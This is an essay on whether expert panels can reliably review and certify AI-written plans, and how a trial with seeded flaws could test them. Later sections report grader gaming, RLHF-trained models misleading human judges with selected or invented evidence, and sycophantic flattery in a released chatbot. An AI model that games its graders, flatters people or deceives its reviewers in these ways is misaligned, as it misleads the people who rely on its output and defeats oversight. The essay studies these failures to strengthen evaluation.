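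A panel that uses a scored checklist must also decide when a reviewer may overrule its verdict. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that professionals who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and end up less accurate than the formula. Suppose the checklist gives the right verdict on 80 of 100 plans and reviewers reverse 15 of its verdicts. Accuracy rises to 85% if ten of those 15 verdicts were wrong, but falls to 75% if only five were. Reversals improve accuracy only when more than half of them are right, and a reviewer who picked verdicts to reverse at random would be right only 20% of the time.

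The hospital can accept worse odds than that when a reviewer wants to stop a plan that has passed, because using a dangerous plan does more harm than delaying a safe one. It can also require the reviewer to name a checkable fact, such as a dialysis machine that sends data to the old system, and not just a dislike of the timetable.

### Flaws that nobody listed

A checklist can make reviewers worse at noticing what isn't on it. The mechanics in the fault-tree experiment gave too little weight to causes missing from the diagram, and reviewers may likewise assume that a checklist covers everything important.

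Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, treat this as a trade-off between two kinds of error. They studied reviews from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that had two committees review the same papers in 2021. They estimate that one reviewer raises only about 6% of the issues that reviewers from the same pool would eventually raise. A paper's score therefore depends heavily on who happens to review it. A shared checklist reduces this luck by drawing every reviewer's attention to the same points, but it also draws everybody's attention away from the same other points. If error means the squared distance from the average score that all eligible reviewers would give unaided:

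average error = variance of the panel's score + (shift caused by the checklist)²

Suppose individual reviewers' scores have a variance of 3, and a checklist halves it. For a panel of three, the checklist reduces the variance of the average score from 1 to 0.5, so it helps as long as it shifts that average by less than √0.5, or about 0.7 points. For a panel of 12, it reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.125, so the shift must be less than about 0.35 points. Adding reviewers reduces the variance but not the shift, so checklists are most useful to small panels.

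The researchers built their checklists from past reviews. With simulated AI reviewers, the checklist cut a three-member committee's error by 58% for NeurIPS papers and 21% for papers from another conference, ICLR. In a test with 20 people, the error in ranking papers fell from 0.48 to 0.22. These results are promising, but error was measured against other reviewers' opinions. If all those reviewers missed a flaw, a checklist that reproduced their view would score well without catching it.

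Their results also suggest that the questions should be broad. With a NeurIPS checklist of 50 broad items, an AI model found 31 of 32 points that human reviewers had raised. With 6,000 narrow items, it found seven. A broad question can cover cases that its author never thought of. For example, "Which devices and programs exchange data with the old records?" could lead someone to the dialysis machines, while "Does the plan cover the laboratory and the pharmacy?" would not.

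The hospital can also ask reviewers to write down their concerns before they see the checklist, so that the checklist can't narrow what they look for. It can then add concerns that come up repeatedly to the next version.

### Rubrics that AI systems learn to satisfy

A rubric that works well as a test may stop working once someone trains a system to pass it. Goel and colleagues saw this during their own training. Scores from the model's own grader kept rising, but scores from a stronger grader, Claude 4 Sonnet, stopped rising after about 120 steps. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers suspect raised the weaker grader's scores. The weaker grader also rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while the stronger one rated them as decreasingly efficient. The researchers used the version of the model from step 100.

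They could spot the problem because they had a better grader available. As they point out, the developers of the most capable models may not have one and would have to rely on human experts.

Human authors also tailor their plans to the checklist. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), a post on the statistics blog Statistical Modeling, argues that checks stop being neutral measurements and start to act as policy once they become part of the review process. If consultants know that the hospital awards ten points for a check of connected software, every plan will soon have a section with that title. Some sections will contain a list that somebody has confirmed with the IT department, and others will just name the laboratory and the pharmacy.

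Secrecy helps to some extent. Goldfarb and colleagues publish their standards but keep their test questions secret so that developers can't train on them. The hospital could likewise tell authors that it will check dependencies without saying which departments it will call. It should also award points for evidence that the author made the check, such as the name of the person who confirmed the list, because evidence is harder to fake than a heading.

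### Plans with no measured outcome

Meehl, Grove and Kuncel could compare experts with rules because they eventually learned the outcomes, such as who had broken parole or done well at work. For many plans, nobody ever learns the outcome, so there is no direct evidence that adding up ratings would identify sound plans better than an overall judgement.

Dawes's equal weights are a partial answer, because the hospital can give five features the same weight without knowing past outcomes. But it still has to choose the right five, and it can't use a formula to find out whether it missed one. Goel and colleagues had the same problem, because they relied on experts' preferences and did not carry out the plans.

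Separate ratings are useful even without an outcome. The hospital can see that a plan lost points on connected software and get an answer from its author before the switch. If several hospitals kept their ratings and recorded which test results and prescriptions went astray after each move, they could eventually find out which features of a plan had mattered. They couldn't do this if their panels had recorded only which plan they preferred.

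## Whether the plans experts prefer work better when carried out

Premise 4 is that plans which pass a panel's review will work. Researchers could test this directly by having a panel score some plans, carrying them all out regardless of score, and checking whether the high-scoring ones did better. This is slow and expensive, so it is rarely done. The best attempt so far is a pair of Stanford University studies on research ideas in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text.

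### The ideas on paper

In the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 NLP researchers $300 each to write a proposal on one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving a model's maths. All the proposals concerned prompting, which means changing a language model's instructions to get better results. For each human proposal, a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one on the same topic. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, discarded the roughly 95% that were near-duplicates, and ranked the rest.

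The proposals were plans, not just ideas. A template asked for the problem, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback in case the method failed. An AI model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them blind, spending about half an hour on each review:

| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 |
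| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 |

The AI ideas' lead on novelty was statistically significant in every analysis. Their lead on excitement was significant in some, and the differences in the other three rows could be due to chance. The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 authors, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on.

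The reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with their excitement scores but only 0.10 with their feasibility scores, so how feasible they judged a plan to be had almost no relation to their overall opinion of it. They agreed with one another only 56% of the time on which ideas were among the best and which were among the worst, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Carrying out 43 of them

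In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 other researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose some topics and received an idea from them at random, without knowing who had written it. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments, such as which dataset to use, but not the method. Each wrote a four-page paper, and 58 reviewers judged the papers and code blind, with four or five reviewers per project.

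| Average score | Human ideas, before and after | Change | AI ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 |

On all four scores, the AI ideas started ahead of the human ideas but fell significantly further and finished behind.

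The study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas were better. When Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately, the human ideas' final lead was statistically significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score. But several reviewers read each project, so one weak project could produce four or five low scores. When the researchers counted each idea once, none of the differences was significant.

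Part of the fall may be due to chance. The 24 AI ideas in the second study began with an average of 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while all 49 AI ideas in the first study averaged 5.48. If reviewers happened to be generous to those 24, their scores would have dropped on a second reading anyway. The human ideas began slightly below their group's average of 5.10. Even if these early differences were all due to chance and each set really started at its group's average, the AI ideas would still have fallen by about 1.4 points and the human ideas by 0.3.

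Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the result either. The people who carried out the AI ideas spent less time (94 hours, compared with 113), but reviewers gave the two groups almost identical marks for code quality and sticking to the original idea.

### What the first reviewers had overlooked

The written reviews suggest why the scores changed. Many of the first reviewers had assumed that the method would work and scored the idea on that basis, while the later reviewers could look at the results. One of the first reviewers wrote that the result was "pretty hard to predict" and that there might not be a paper if the method failed.

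After the plans were carried out, reviewers also noticed missing baselines (the existing methods that a new one should beat) and missing ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters). Si and colleagues report that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked these gaps, even though baselines are a standard requirement in this field and nearly all of those reviewers had refereed for major conferences.

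The people carrying out the ideas found other gaps. One AI proposal relied on a set of ethical dilemmas from a named dataset, but no such data existed. Another called for two real datasets that lacked the information about speakers that the experiment needed. Like the hospital's missing check, these faults appear only when someone tries to carry out a plan that reads well.

Six AI ideas proposed paying experts or native speakers to rate a model's output, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. In one case, a reviewer had praised the plan to use native speakers as potentially a major contribution, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. The plan had therefore won credit for a step that was never likely to happen. However, leaving out all six ideas didn't change the main results.

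This is probably the closest evidence on premise 2, since blinded experts read AI-written plans and missed reasoning that the plans needed. It doesn't give a detection rate, because the researchers counted how often reviews mentioned each subject, not how many gaps each reviewer caught. Some of the first reviewers may also have noticed a missing baseline but thought it was too early to raise it.

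### Whether early scores predicted later ones

A panel's average can be wrong about a whole group of plans and still put the plans within the group in the right order. An appendix to the second study checks this by correlating each idea's early and late scores:

| Correlation of early and late scores | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
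| Human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Most of these are close to zero. The AI ideas that had excited the first reviewers most tended to excite the later ones least.

These figures are very imprecise because there were so few ideas. The true correlation for the AI ideas' effectiveness could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54, and even the −0.32 could be due to chance. The early scores were also noisy. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalysed the novelty ratings of 98 proposals from the first study and estimated their reliability at 0.42, with a range from 0.11 to 0.61. A score's correlation with any other measure can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so such scores could not have a correlation above about 0.64 with anything. The appendix gives no sign that the panel's early scores were useful, though it doesn't rule that out.

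The late scores are also expert ratings and may contain errors. The effectiveness score is the most trustworthy because reviewers based it on measured results. The fall in the AI ideas' novelty scores is odder, because carrying out an idea doesn't change how new it is, and the human ideas' novelty scores hardly moved. Perhaps the AI proposals made ordinary methods sound new, and the finished papers made it clearer that the methods were ordinary.

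Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024 and is far weaker than current models, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how today's AI-written plans would fare. The ideas were also all about prompting. The evidence about the reviewers is less likely to be out of date, because reviewers have changed much less than the models have.

### Picking the idea that will work

A related experiment used benchmark results instead of the late ratings. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked which had done better in the experiments. Twenty-five NLP researchers, five for each topic, predicted the winners of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each.

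The majority of the five experts picked the winner in 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about what chance would give. With so few pairs, their true success rate could be as high as 63%, and the researchers chose these pairs to be difficult. But the experts had the knowledge of the field and the description of each plan that premise 4 requires of a panel, and these didn't help them here.

The experts' votes matched the majority vote 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with agreement among conference reviewers. This figure overstates the experts' agreement, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time.

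A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could look up related papers, picked the winner in 64.4% of the same pairs and in 77% of the full set of 1,585. Without that training, GPT-4.1 did no better than chance. The descriptions therefore contain some information about which plans will work, at least in this field, but learning to use it seems to take thousands of known results, and few researchers ever see that many. The experts also often picked the more mathematically complicated idea when it was the one that failed.

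### Radiotherapy plans for real patients

In an older case from medicine, doctors chose between human and machine radiotherapy plans and then used the ones they chose. A radiotherapy plan specifies where the beams should go and how much radiation each part of the body should receive. *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy et al., 2021) compared specialists' plans for prostate cancer with an algorithm's at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. The algorithm had learned from the plans of 99 earlier patients.

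The treating physicians compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was which. The first 50 patients had already been treated, so for them the exercise was a simulation. For the next 50, the hospital delivered whichever plan the physician chose.

| | Simulation | Real treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine plan chosen over the human one | 83% | 61% |

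When patients' treatment depended on the choice, the physicians still chose the machine's plan more often than not, but by a much smaller margin than in the simulation. The share of plans they found acceptable changed little. The simulation was therefore a fairly good guide to how often such physicians would find plans acceptable in practice, but a poor guide to how often they would prefer the machine's.

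In *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, Ridley quotes the researchers' explanation that the main cause was a change in physicians' perception of machine learning and preference for it. That is puzzling if the blinding worked, since physicians can't distrust a plan for being machine-made unless they suspect that it is. Some may have recognised the machine's plans. Others may have looked harder, or put more weight on small risks, once a mistake could hurt somebody. In either case, a panel that reviews plans as an exercise may not apply the standards it would use if the plans were going to be carried out.

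The study measured what physicians chose, not whether the treatment worked, so it doesn't show which set of choices was better for patients. The hospital was satisfied enough to start using the software. UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), an announcement from the network that runs the centre, says that most of its prostate patients were by then receiving machine-generated plans. Building the software took about six months, and getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years.

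Later studies in other hospitals have mostly confirmed that automated plans are usable. *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy* (Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Heidelberg University Hospital of a system that also outlined the tissue to be treated. Blinded physicians found its plans acceptable for 19 of 22 patients (86%). They preferred the conventional plan for 11 patients and the automated one for four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They judged the two plans equivalent for six patients and rejected both for the remaining one.

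Every automated plan covered its target well, compared with 19 of the 22 conventional plans. But the automated targets were smaller, with a median volume of 54 cubic centimetres compared with 68, and physicians sometimes thought they left out tissue that needed treatment. A coverage score doesn't reflect such omissions, because it measures only how well a plan covers the target as drawn. Neugebauer and colleagues therefore decided against a purely numerical comparison of the doses. They also point out that a smaller target isn't necessarily worse, and that the humans had MRI scans for ten of the patients, while the automated system had to rely on CT.

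Van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues (2026) followed 78 patients with throat cancer in Groningen over 28 months (*Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use*). A review team accepted every plan, but only after a human planner had spent about two hours adjusting the machine's draft. For every fifth patient, a planner also made a plan from scratch as a check. In these 16 cases, the machine-based plans gave a slightly lower dose to the salivary glands but met all the clinical goals for only 14 patients, while the manual plans met them for all 16. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script*, which covers three years of treating head and neck cancer, reports that physicians were more likely to accept automated plans than manual ones.

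These follow-up studies measured approval, radiation doses and predicted side effects. The link between dose and a patient's health is well studied, and it is much closer than the link between a reader's impression and the patient's health. But the studies leave open whether patients on the plans that physicians preferred lived longer or had fewer complications.

### What experts catch that automatic tests miss

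The Heidelberg targets are one example of experts noticing something that a measurement did not capture. Software provides more examples, because programmers can both run automatic tests on a program and ask an experienced colleague to read it.

*Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared reviewers' judgements of AI-written code with whether the code passed tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers judged that none of it was ready to merge into the projects. Code that worked often lacked tests of its own or adequate documentation, or was hard to read and maintain.

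For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four software project maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes. METR estimated that about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests would not have been merged. The maintainers also approved only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and the estimate accounts for this.

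These results favor expert review. The maintainers noticed omissions, such as missing tests and documentation, and Epoch's staff detected a difference between two models that did not appear in the benchmark index. Anyone who judged the models by automatic scores alone would have overestimated them.

However, the experts in these cases had advantages that a panel reading a plan lacks. They judged finished code, which they could run. They applied a standard they use every week, in a project they knew well, and they deal with the consequences of their mistakes. This is close to the practice with feedback that Kahneman and Klein require for trusting an expert's intuition. The first Stanford reviewers had only a proposal and half an hour.

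The software studies also show that whether a plan appears to "work" depends on what is checked. Test suites don't detect unreadable code, and if the hospital counts its move as a success because every record arrived in the new system, it could similarly miss the pharmacy's outdated allergy list. Experts therefore need to examine the results as well.

### Plans for AI agents

AI agents make it easy to carry out a plan many times, so researchers can measure directly whether having it helps. Li, Ning and Kong did this in *The Default Trap* (2026), using three models from OpenAI and Google on 40 tasks, such as changing a flight booking or handling a customer's order. No experts rated the plans. Each model did each task with a plan that told it to look up one piece of information first, with a plan that told it to start with a different piece, and with no plan.

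On the customer-service tasks, the plans had a strong effect on what the models did first. Switching from one plan to the other changed the chance of looking up a given item first by 82 to 100 percentage points. But this did little for the results:

| Model and tasks | Success with no plan | With plan A | With plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, retail | 80.0% | 77.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, airline | 30.8% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
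| GPT-5.4 mini, office and travel apps | 75.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, office and travel apps | 100.0% | 86.1% | 80.6% |

Across all the comparisons, giving a model a plan changed its success rate by between −19.4 and +8.3 points. Most of the differences could be due to chance, though Li and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the plans had no effect. On the airline tasks, following a plan made Gemini use about 50% more tokens (the units of text users pay for), with no clear gain in success.

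The trap in the title is testing whether a plan matters by removing it. In a separate set of retail runs, Luna looked up the first item 91% of the time with plan A, 85% with no plan, and 0.3% with plan B. Removing plan A made little difference only because it recommended what Luna would have done anyway. When the researchers reversed the order of a customer's records, the models' habits changed, and so did the apparent effect of removing each plan.

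An agent can start a sensible plan exactly as written without the plan improving anything. These tasks allowed both orders, so the plans had limited room to help. A plan might matter a great deal if it included a check the agent would otherwise have skipped. But we can't tell from a panel's high rating whether the agent needed the plan, and Oota and colleagues found that agents often don't complete the steps in plans they write themselves.

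*AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to combining ratings with results. It evaluates CellForge, a team of AI agents that designs models of how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes. Three biologists scored CellForge's research plans blind against plans from other AI systems, including OpenAI's and Google's research tools, and preferred CellForge's on most criteria. Five AI judges, whose scores agreed closely, gave CellForge the highest average in 14 of 15 comparisons.

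Tang and colleagues rightly state that neither set of ratings amounts to independent biological validation or is evidence of how well the finished models perform. CellForge carried out its plans, and the resulting models were competitive with ones designed by people. One had the lowest error on the most affected genes in a standard genetic dataset, and another came second to a specialised human-designed model at predicting responses to drugs. But these results can't confirm the biologists' preferences, because nobody built models from the rival systems' plans, which might have worked just as well.

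The results also leave out some failures. If CellForge's agents couldn't turn a plan into a working model after repeated attempts, the researchers excluded that run and started another. This is reasonable for measuring the quality of finished models, but measuring how often an approved plan works would require counting the excluded runs.

### When approval becomes the training target

So far, whoever wrote the plans has had no particular reason to fool the panel. This changes when developers train a model on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they approved more likely. A model can get more approval by doing better work or by making its mistakes harder to see, and training rewards both if the judges can't tell them apart.

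Suppose that 700 of 1,000 plans are sound and 300 are flawed, and that a panel approves 95% of the sound ones and 40% of the flawed ones. It approves 785 plans, of which 85% are sound. Now suppose that training makes the flawed plans more convincing, so that the panel approves 64% of them, while the number of sound plans stays the same:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans approved | 665 | 665 |
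| Flawed plans approved | 120 | 192 |
| Approval rate | 79% | 86% |
| Share of approved plans that are sound | 85% | 78% |

No plan has improved, and the hospital would be using 72 more flawed plans. The developer would still report progress, because the approval rate has gone up.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to win human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programming problems. The trained models supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and their incorrect programs contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for.

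That last detail is the most worrying for panels. A model trained to please reviewers would write plans with excellent budgets and timetables, because reviewers look at those. Its training would not lead it to include a check of connected software if reviewers never ask about one. Those experiments used small models and hurried judges. A panel with more time would catch more faults, but only those its members are able to find.

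The problem appeared in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update was trained with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers had rightly said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users who enjoyed the flattery and released the update anyway.

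Replacing the human judges with an AI grader doesn't remove the incentive to produce plans that appeal to the judge. Goel and colleagues found that their research-plan model's scores from its own grader kept rising after its scores from a stronger grader had stopped improving.

Training on results instead of approval is a possible alternative. Wen and colleagues suggest that their outcome predictor could serve as the reward for a system that generates research ideas. It picked the better idea 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects from the Stanford research. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has since introduced 11,488 pairs of ideas with known benchmark results for training small models to make such forecasts. However, a system trained this way could still learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. The method also needs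 thousands of plans with results measured in the same way, which exist for AI research but not for hospital software projects.

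## What a panel must show before its verdict can serve as a certificate

A developer could promise the hospital "expert-level plans", but nobody could test that promise or tell when it had stopped being true. A certificate takes the place of reading the plans, so it has to say who may rely on it, which plans it covers, what standard they meet and when it expires. For the hospital's move to a new records system, it might read:

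> Hospitals with their own IT department may use version 3.2 of this system to plan a move between patient-records systems, if they give it a full list of their equipment. At most 5% of its plans lack a check whose absence could harm a patient. This certificate lasts 12 months, or until the model, its instructions or its tools change.

The IT department matters because its staff may catch some of the faulty 5%, whereas a small clinic would depend completely on the plan. The equipment list also matters, because a system that plans well with one may plan badly without one.

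The certificate needs an expiry clause because the panel's evidence applies only to the model it tested, though a later one may well be better. When Litvak tested AI reviewers, he had to record the date of each run because providers keep several of the model names he used when they update the models behind them. The two commercial tools gave no version number. A hospital that relies on such a system may be using a different model in July from the one a panel tested in June.

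Certifying a system is also a much bigger step than approving a plan. A panel that finds a gap in one plan can phone the pharmacy and correct it. If a system writes 4,000 plans a year and 5% have a serious gap, 200 hospitals get a faulty plan that nobody has reviewed. These plans may all have the same fault, because a system that omits dialysis machines will do so wherever they are connected, while a consultant who forgets them affects only her own clients.

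### What a wrong pass costs

The 5% in the example should come from how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that using a flawed plan does 19 times as much harm as needlessly delaying a sound one. The hospital should then use a plan only if its chance of being flawed is below 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. For a student's research plan, a wrong pass wastes three months and a wrong rejection loses a good idea. Those might be equally bad, in which case any plan more likely sound than not would be worth trying.

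When a panel reviewing treatment plans misses gaps, the system looks safer than it is, and patients are harmed. The same mistake has the opposite effect when developers use experts to measure a model's dangerous capabilities. The experts judge whether the model's plans for a harmful task would work, and the developer uses their verdict to decide on safeguards. If the experts overlook a missing step, they will pass a plan that would have failed, and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

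Overstating a danger is usually better than understating it, but it may lead a developer to withhold a useful model or work on the wrong safeguards. And if the experts already pass a weak model's plans, their verdicts can't show when a later model becomes dangerous.

### Assay sensitivity

Drug regulators have long dealt with a similar problem. A company may argue that a new drug works because it does about as well as an established one. But the two drugs would also do equally well if neither had worked in that trial, perhaps because patients skipped their pills or would have recovered anyway.

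FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) therefore requires assay sensitivity, which is a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. US, European and Japanese regulators developed E10 together, and the European Medicines Agency still refers to it in its draft guideline on trials of this kind.

A trial that finds a difference between two drugs has shown that it can detect one, but a trial that finds no difference needs separate evidence of this ability, which is called assay sensitivity. The evidence can come from similar past trials, if they have regularly found a difference between the established drug and a placebo, or from a third group of patients who receive a placebo in the same trial. If the established drug clearly beats the placebo and the new drug matches the established one, the new drug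 probably works.

When a panel judges plans, the AI's plans correspond to the new drug, good professional plans to the established drug, and plans with known gaps to the placebo. As in the Kavli study, a tie between the AI's plans and the professional ones means little unless the same panel also rates the plans with gaps lower. A clear preference for the AI's plans isn't enough either, because it shows only that the panel could detect some difference, which might have been the formatting.

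E10 also covers trials meant to show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect. Such a trial should ordinarily include another drug that does cause it, to show that the researchers would have noticed the effect. "These plans have no serious gaps" is the same kind of claim. The rule applies in reverse to dangerous capabilities. Before a developer takes experts' objections as proof that a model's plans are harmless, it needs evidence that those experts would recognise a plan that works. It could get some by testing them on harmless plans of similar complexity.

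A company running a trial meant to show a difference has a strong reason to be careful, because careless work makes success less likely. The FDA warns that this incentive may be much weaker when the aim is to show no difference, because many kinds of carelessness hide differences. Similarly, a developer that wants a certificate has little reason to pay for slow, suspicious reviewers.

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) included a check of this kind. It compared AI reviewers' reports on papers with their reports on versions whose research logic had been broken. None of the AI reviewers' reports changed significantly. A set of reference reviews, labelled "oracle", changed significantly on every measure, so the edits were not trivial and the measures were not too crude to detect the damage.

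### A trial with seeded flaws

A trial that could support a certificate starts with plans known to be sound. The researchers draw requests at random from the kind of work the certificate will cover, collect plans for them, and have people with access to each site check and repair those plans. Even plans written by professionals need this check. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI auditors to compare 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations, and the auditors found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

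Next, the researchers make a second version of each plan with one necessary piece of reasoning removed. This is hard because documents repeat information. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI evaluation, tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. If the hospital plan's table of risks still mentions "interfaces with pharmacy", a reviewer who doesn't complain may not have missed anything.

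The planted gaps should be ones that a competent author might leave. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) introduced missing, unnecessary and misordered steps into AI-written plans, choosing errors that could arise from misreading the task rather than ones that were obvious blunders. The damaged version must also be as fluent as the original. *DREAM* (2026) describes reports built this way, with circular arguments and unsupported claims inside a well-organised text.

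Someone then has to confirm that each gap matters. *Tampered ML* (2026) offers a useful procedure. Its reviewers saw an original experiment design and a tampered one side by side and chose the sounder one. After choosing, they learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was fair and consequential. The trial should use people other than the panel's reviewers for this step, since anyone who has seen both versions can no longer review either one blind.

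The researchers also need to grade how serious each gap is, using written rules. Fox and colleagues found a kappa of 0.18 when two AI models graded the importance of clinical details without written rules. Kappa was 0.66 when a different pair of models used a written rubric.

The panel then reviews the plans without knowing who wrote them or which ones the researchers have altered. No reviewer sees both versions of a plan. Reviewers also shouldn't know how many plans are flawed, because people who expect a flaw in every second plan will look harder than they would at work. Expecting few flaws is also a problem. The FDA notes that staff who know every patient is taking an active drug may tend to read blood pressures as normal.

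Before giving any overall verdict, each reviewer writes down the flaws they have found. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a protocol for a study of AI-written discharge documents, similarly has the treating physician rate each document's quality and list its errors under seven headings, including omissions. In a certification trial, a reviewer would get credit only for naming the actual gap in the plan, not for giving it a low score because of its tone.

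The researchers must also report how often reviewers object to the sound versions. Fox and colleagues tested one automated method whose natural rule flagged 98.7% of the clean notes, so it would have been useless even though it would have caught nearly every omission.

The pass mark has to be fixed before anyone sees the results. The earlier example required that the panel pass no more than about 12% of flawed plans. Suppose the trial includes 110 flawed plans, and the panel qualifies if it passes at most seven of them. A panel whose true error rate is 12% has a 4% chance of qualifying, and one whose true rate is 5% has an 81% chance. These figures assume that each plan is an independent test, so the trial would need more plans if the same few people read them all.

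Finally, the hospitals carry out a random sample of the unaltered plans that passed and record what goes wrong. Only this step can reveal gaps that nobody thought of, since seeded flaws test whether reviewers notice gaps the researchers already had in mind. Hospitals can first rehearse a move on a copy of their systems, which would also let them try some plans the panel rejected.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, ran an experiment that resembles part of this trial. They asked twenty professionals with varying experience of data science, including designers, engineers and product managers, to improve an AI-written plan for studying how employees adopted Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The researchers had planted five weaknesses in the plan. Twelve participants noticed that it excluded everyone who hadn't used Copilot, though a study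 of adoption needs non-users for comparison. Only four objected to a rule that treated any correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion. Across all five weaknesses, the twenty participants made 39 of a possible 100 catches.

The participants then evaluated a finished analysis with eight planted defects. Nobody noticed that the write-up never stated the main result, that there was almost no relationship. The participants weren't an expert panel, and the two tasks together took half an hour. The study also included no sound version of the plan, so the results don't show how many false alarms the same people would have raised.

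### What 30 clean plans prove

Suppose a panel qualifies, reviews 30 of the AI system's own plans and finds no serious flaw. The system's true flaw rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is *p* and the panel catches every flaw, the chance of 30 clean plans is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This falls to 5% when:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

So the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 10%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same result. If something has not happened in *n* cases, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, or 10% for 30 plans. The statistician James Hanley published the rule in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons.

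This assumes that a clean report means a clean plan. If the panel catches only a share *d* of serious flaws, it will report a flaw in a share *d* × *p* of plans. The 9.5% limit then applies to *d* × *p*, and the limit on *p* itself is 0.095/*d*. The table uses the two detection rates worked out earlier for a panel of five:

| How the panel decides | Serious flaws caught | Upper limit after 30 clean plans | Clean plans needed for a 5% limit |
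|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect panel | 100% | 10% | 59 |
| Acts on any reviewer's concern | 82% | 12% | 72 |
| Acts only if a majority agree | 15% | 65% | 408 |

Under the majority rule, a system could receive 30 clean reports in a row even if nearly two-thirds of its plans were seriously flawed. Changing how the hospital handles objections would strengthen the certificate far more than adding another 30 plans.

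A panel that qualified in the trial would have shown that it catches at least 88% of flaws. If it then found no flaws in 30 plans, the upper limit on the share of flawed plans would be about 11%. Lowering that limit to 5% would require 67 plans with no flaws found. Since the trial and the review each carry a 5% risk of error, the hospital could be at least 90% confident in the combined result. These figures assume that the system's real flaws are about as easy to spot as the planted ones.

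The developer also has to report every attempt. A system with a 10% flaw rate has a 4% chance of producing 30 clean plans, which even a perfect panel would pass. If the developer tries five fresh samples of 30 and publishes the best, the chance of a clean result rises to 19%.

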